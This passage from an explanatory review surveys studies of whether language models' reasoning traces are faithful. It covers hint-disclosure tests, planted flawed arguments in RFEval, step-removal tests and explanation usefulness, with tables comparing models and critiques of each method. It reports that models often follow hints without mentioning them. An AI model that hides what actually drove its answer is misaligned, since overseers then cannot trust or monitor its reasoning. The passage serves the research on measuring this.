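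Siegel and colleagues therefore also plotted the share of influential words that each model mentioned against the share of irrelevant ones. A pretrained model and its tuned version often fell at different points on the same curve, which suggests that tuning had changed how much the model mentioned but not how well it distinguished influential words from irrelevant ones. Larger models mentioned a larger share of the influential words for the same share of irrelevant ones.

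Researchers can also follow a single model through its training, because AI2 released versions of OLMo 3 from each stage. Mayne and colleagues found that its explanations became no more useful, or slightly less, during the later stages of pretraining. They improved after the model learned to imitate example responses, and kept improving through training on preferences and reinforcement learning. The 32-billion-parameter reasoning version reached its highest score, 34.3%, at the end of training. The score fell when AI2 trained the model on further examples of ordinary responses to make the version without long reasoning.

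Dhoot and colleagues' hint test on the same family gave a different result. After preference training, OLMo 3 failed to mention more of the hints it followed than it did before. The two results are compatible, because a model can learn to describe how it weighs a patient's age and symptoms and still fail to mention that a tag in the prompt revealed the answer. Whether later training makes OLMo 3 more faithful therefore depends on how faithfulness is measured.

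### Reasoning training and hints

Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 and Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, found that DeepSeek R1 and reasoning models built on Qwen and Gemini were much more likely than the ordinary models tested to describe how a hint influenced their answers. When a professor's suggestion changed the model's answer to an MMLU question, R1 described its influence 59% of the time, compared with 7% for DeepSeek's ordinary model. Another experiment gave some evidence that training with reward models, which score responses by how much people are likely to prefer them, makes traces less faithful.

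Because all the questions came from MMLU, the study doesn't show whether the advantage holds on harder ones. Chen and colleagues' experiment with extra reinforcement learning tested both MMLU and the harder GPQA. Training a version of Claude on difficult mathematics and programming problems initially raised its faithfulness by a relative 63% on MMLU and 41% on GPQA. The scores then levelled off at 28% and 20%, despite further training. If those increases cover the whole rise to the plateau, the model started at about 17% on MMLU and 14% on GPQA, and the gap between the two sets would have grown from about 3 percentage points to 8.

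Young compared 12 reasoning models with 7 to 685 billion parameters and concluded that training method predicts faithfulness better than size does. However, the models come from nine families, so few pairs differ only in size. Their training also differs in data and many other details, which makes it hard to attribute differences in faithfulness to a particular method.

### Reasoning training and planted arguments

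Tests that alter the trace give a less favourable picture of reinforcement learning. Han, Lee and Do (2026), in *RFEval*, had OpenAI's o3 write a plausible but flawed argument for a wrong answer to each of 7,186 problems. They put the argument at the start of a model's thinking and let the model continue. To pass, a model has to meet two conditions:

- Consistency: in both the normal and the altered run, the reasoning, explanation and answer support the same conclusion, or the text explains why the conclusion changed.
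- Influence: the planted argument changes the conclusion of the model's reasoning or its answer.

The 12 open reasoning models failed in 49.7% of cases, mostly on consistency. Failures were most common in mathematics and programming. Model size didn't reliably predict the results. Comparisons within model families suggested that reinforcement learning for correct answers, added after training on example responses, can lower the score without lowering accuracy.

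The condition on influence makes this result harder to interpret. Under the paper's definition, a model fails if it notices the planted flaw, points it out and returns to its original answer, because neither conclusion has changed. Reinforcement learning for correct answers should encourage such recovery, and mathematical errors are often easy to check. Jia and Mu's test has the same weakness. But most failures in *RFEval* were failures of consistency, so recovery from errors probably explains only some of them.

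### Removing one step at a time

Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, reach the opposite conclusion about reinforcement learning. They removed one sentence at a time from the traces of 16 large models and counted how often the answer changed, which they call step necessity. They also tested whether a single sentence was enough to recover the original answer. These are some of their results on SST-2, a set of film review excerpts that a model labels as positive or negative, and on GSM8K:

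| Model | Answer changes without a step, SST-2 | Answer changes without a step, GSM8K | One step is enough, SST-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 88.3% | 87.5% | 1.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 39.8% | 91.3% | 44.3% |
| Nemotron-Ultra | 6.4% | 88.7% | 68.0% |
| Grok-4, reasoning | 1.4% | 15.7% | 96.8% |
| Grok-4, non-reasoning | 7.2% | 6.5% | 89.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.1% | 8.8% | 98.2% |
| Small models, 0.8B to 8B (average) | 8% | 55% | 76% |

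Basu and Chakraborty argue that reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks makes a model's answers depend on its steps, while merely producing thinking text does not. Step necessity varies widely among reasoning models, but their explanation for this is weak. They acknowledge that xAI hasn't disclosed how it trained Grok-4's reasoning mode, and that they classified the mode by its behaviour. Grok-4 is therefore not independent evidence for their account of what causes that behaviour. They also class GPT-OSS-120B as a general-purpose model, though Han and colleagues include it among their reasoning models. Its step necessity was 0.3% on SST-2 and 10.9% on GSM8K.

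The DeepSeek models also complicate the comparison. The full R1 has 671 billion parameters, but the two versions that Basu and Chakraborty tested have 32 and 70 billion. Those sizes match two of R1's distilled versions, which were trained on its output instead of by reinforcement learning. Both are also much smaller than DeepSeek V3.2, the 685-billion-parameter model in the comparison, whose answer on GSM8K changed only 3.6% of the time. A smaller model would be expected to depend more on its steps anyway. Consistent with this, the small models' answers on GSM8K changed 55% of the time on average, compared with less than 11% for most of the large general-purpose models.

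The highest scores may be partly an artefact. SST-2 has only two possible answers, so a model guessing at random after seeing one step would recover its original answer about half the time, but o4-mini did so only 1.6% of the time. This is more plausibly because it often gave no answer that the scoring program could read than because a single step made it reverse its answer on almost every review. Unreadable answers would also make each removed step look necessary.

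A similar doubt applies to Kimi-K2.5, a large model from Moonshot. It got 3% of the reviews right when it had to answer directly, and 0% with stricter format instructions. Basu and Chakraborty say this rules out a formatting problem, but a model that couldn't judge the reviews would still get about 50% right by guessing.

Even with perfect scoring, removing one step would not show how much a model depends on its trace as a whole. A later sentence may repeat the missing result, or the model may be able to recompute it. In the problem about Maya's pens, deleting "12 × 4 = 48" does not change the answer if the next line reads "48 − 9 = 39". A low score can therefore mean that the trace is redundant, rather than that the model's answer was fixed beforehand.

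The results also don't show a consistent effect of difficulty. Of the 12 models with scores on both sets, six had higher step necessity on GSM8K and six on SST-2. Even a consistent difference would be weak evidence about difficulty alone, because the two sets differ in so many other ways.

More reasoning when answering doesn't seem to make models' explanations much more useful either. When Mayne and colleagues varied the reasoning effort of two models, Claude Sonnet 4.5's explanations were slightly more useful at the highest setting than with no reasoning, while GPT-5.2's showed no clear change.

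### Do the gains reach hard and unfamiliar problems?

A higher average doesn't show that traces hold up better on hard problems. Suppose a small model's traces are faithful on 50% of easy problems and 40% of hard ones, and a large model's on 80% and 60%. The average rises from 45% to 70%, but the loss on hard problems doubles from 10 points to 20. Answering this question requires a study that varies the model and the problems together, and there are few of those:

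| Study | What differs between models | What differs between problems | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lanham and colleagues | Size | Sums of 2 to 16 numbers | Larger models and easier sums both raise the same-answer rate |
| Bentham and colleagues | Size (three Llama 2 models) | Two-digit and three-digit sums | The 13B model changes its answer most often on both |
| Chen and colleagues | Amount of reinforcement learning | MMLU and GPQA | Hint disclosure levels off at 28% and 20% |
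| Zhao and colleagues | Size (62,000 to 3 billion parameters) | Familiar and unfamiliar letter puzzles | Similar failures at all sizes |
| Zhang and colleagues | Whether the reward covers steps as well as answers | Arithmetic problems within and beyond the training depth | On deeper problems, 4 to 5 points more solutions with correct steps and answers |
| Siegel and colleagues | Size, instruction tuning | Three question sets, not ranked by difficulty | Larger models score higher; tuning has mixed effects |
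| Mayne and colleagues | Size, training stage | Seven datasets, not ranked by difficulty | Gains with size in small models; gains in later training |
| Kalyvas and colleagues | Size | Two tasks, not ranked by difficulty | Larger models score higher |
| Han and colleagues | Size, reinforcement learning | Seven tasks, not ranked by difficulty | No reliable effect of size; reinforcement learning can lower the score |
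| Basu and Chakraborty | Type of model | Six tasks, not ranked by difficulty | Reasoning models differ widely |

The first five studies measure different properties. The two on addition measure how much answers depend on the trace, Chen and colleagues measure whether traces disclose hints, and the other two measure whether the steps are correct. Only Chen and colleagues' experiment provides direct evidence about faithfulness, and it used one model and relied on the imperfect comparison between MMLU and GPQA.

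Mayne and colleagues found that models' explanations improved predictions by 11.9 percentage points when the models expressed high confidence in an answer, compared with 4.5 points when confidence was low. Explanations helped more at high confidence than at medium confidence in all the proprietary families, but not consistently in the small open models. The models' confidence was a poor guide to which questions they found hard, since their low-confidence answers were right more often (68%) than their high-confidence ones (57%). These results are therefore at best indirect evidence that explanations are less useful on harder questions, even for the most capable models.
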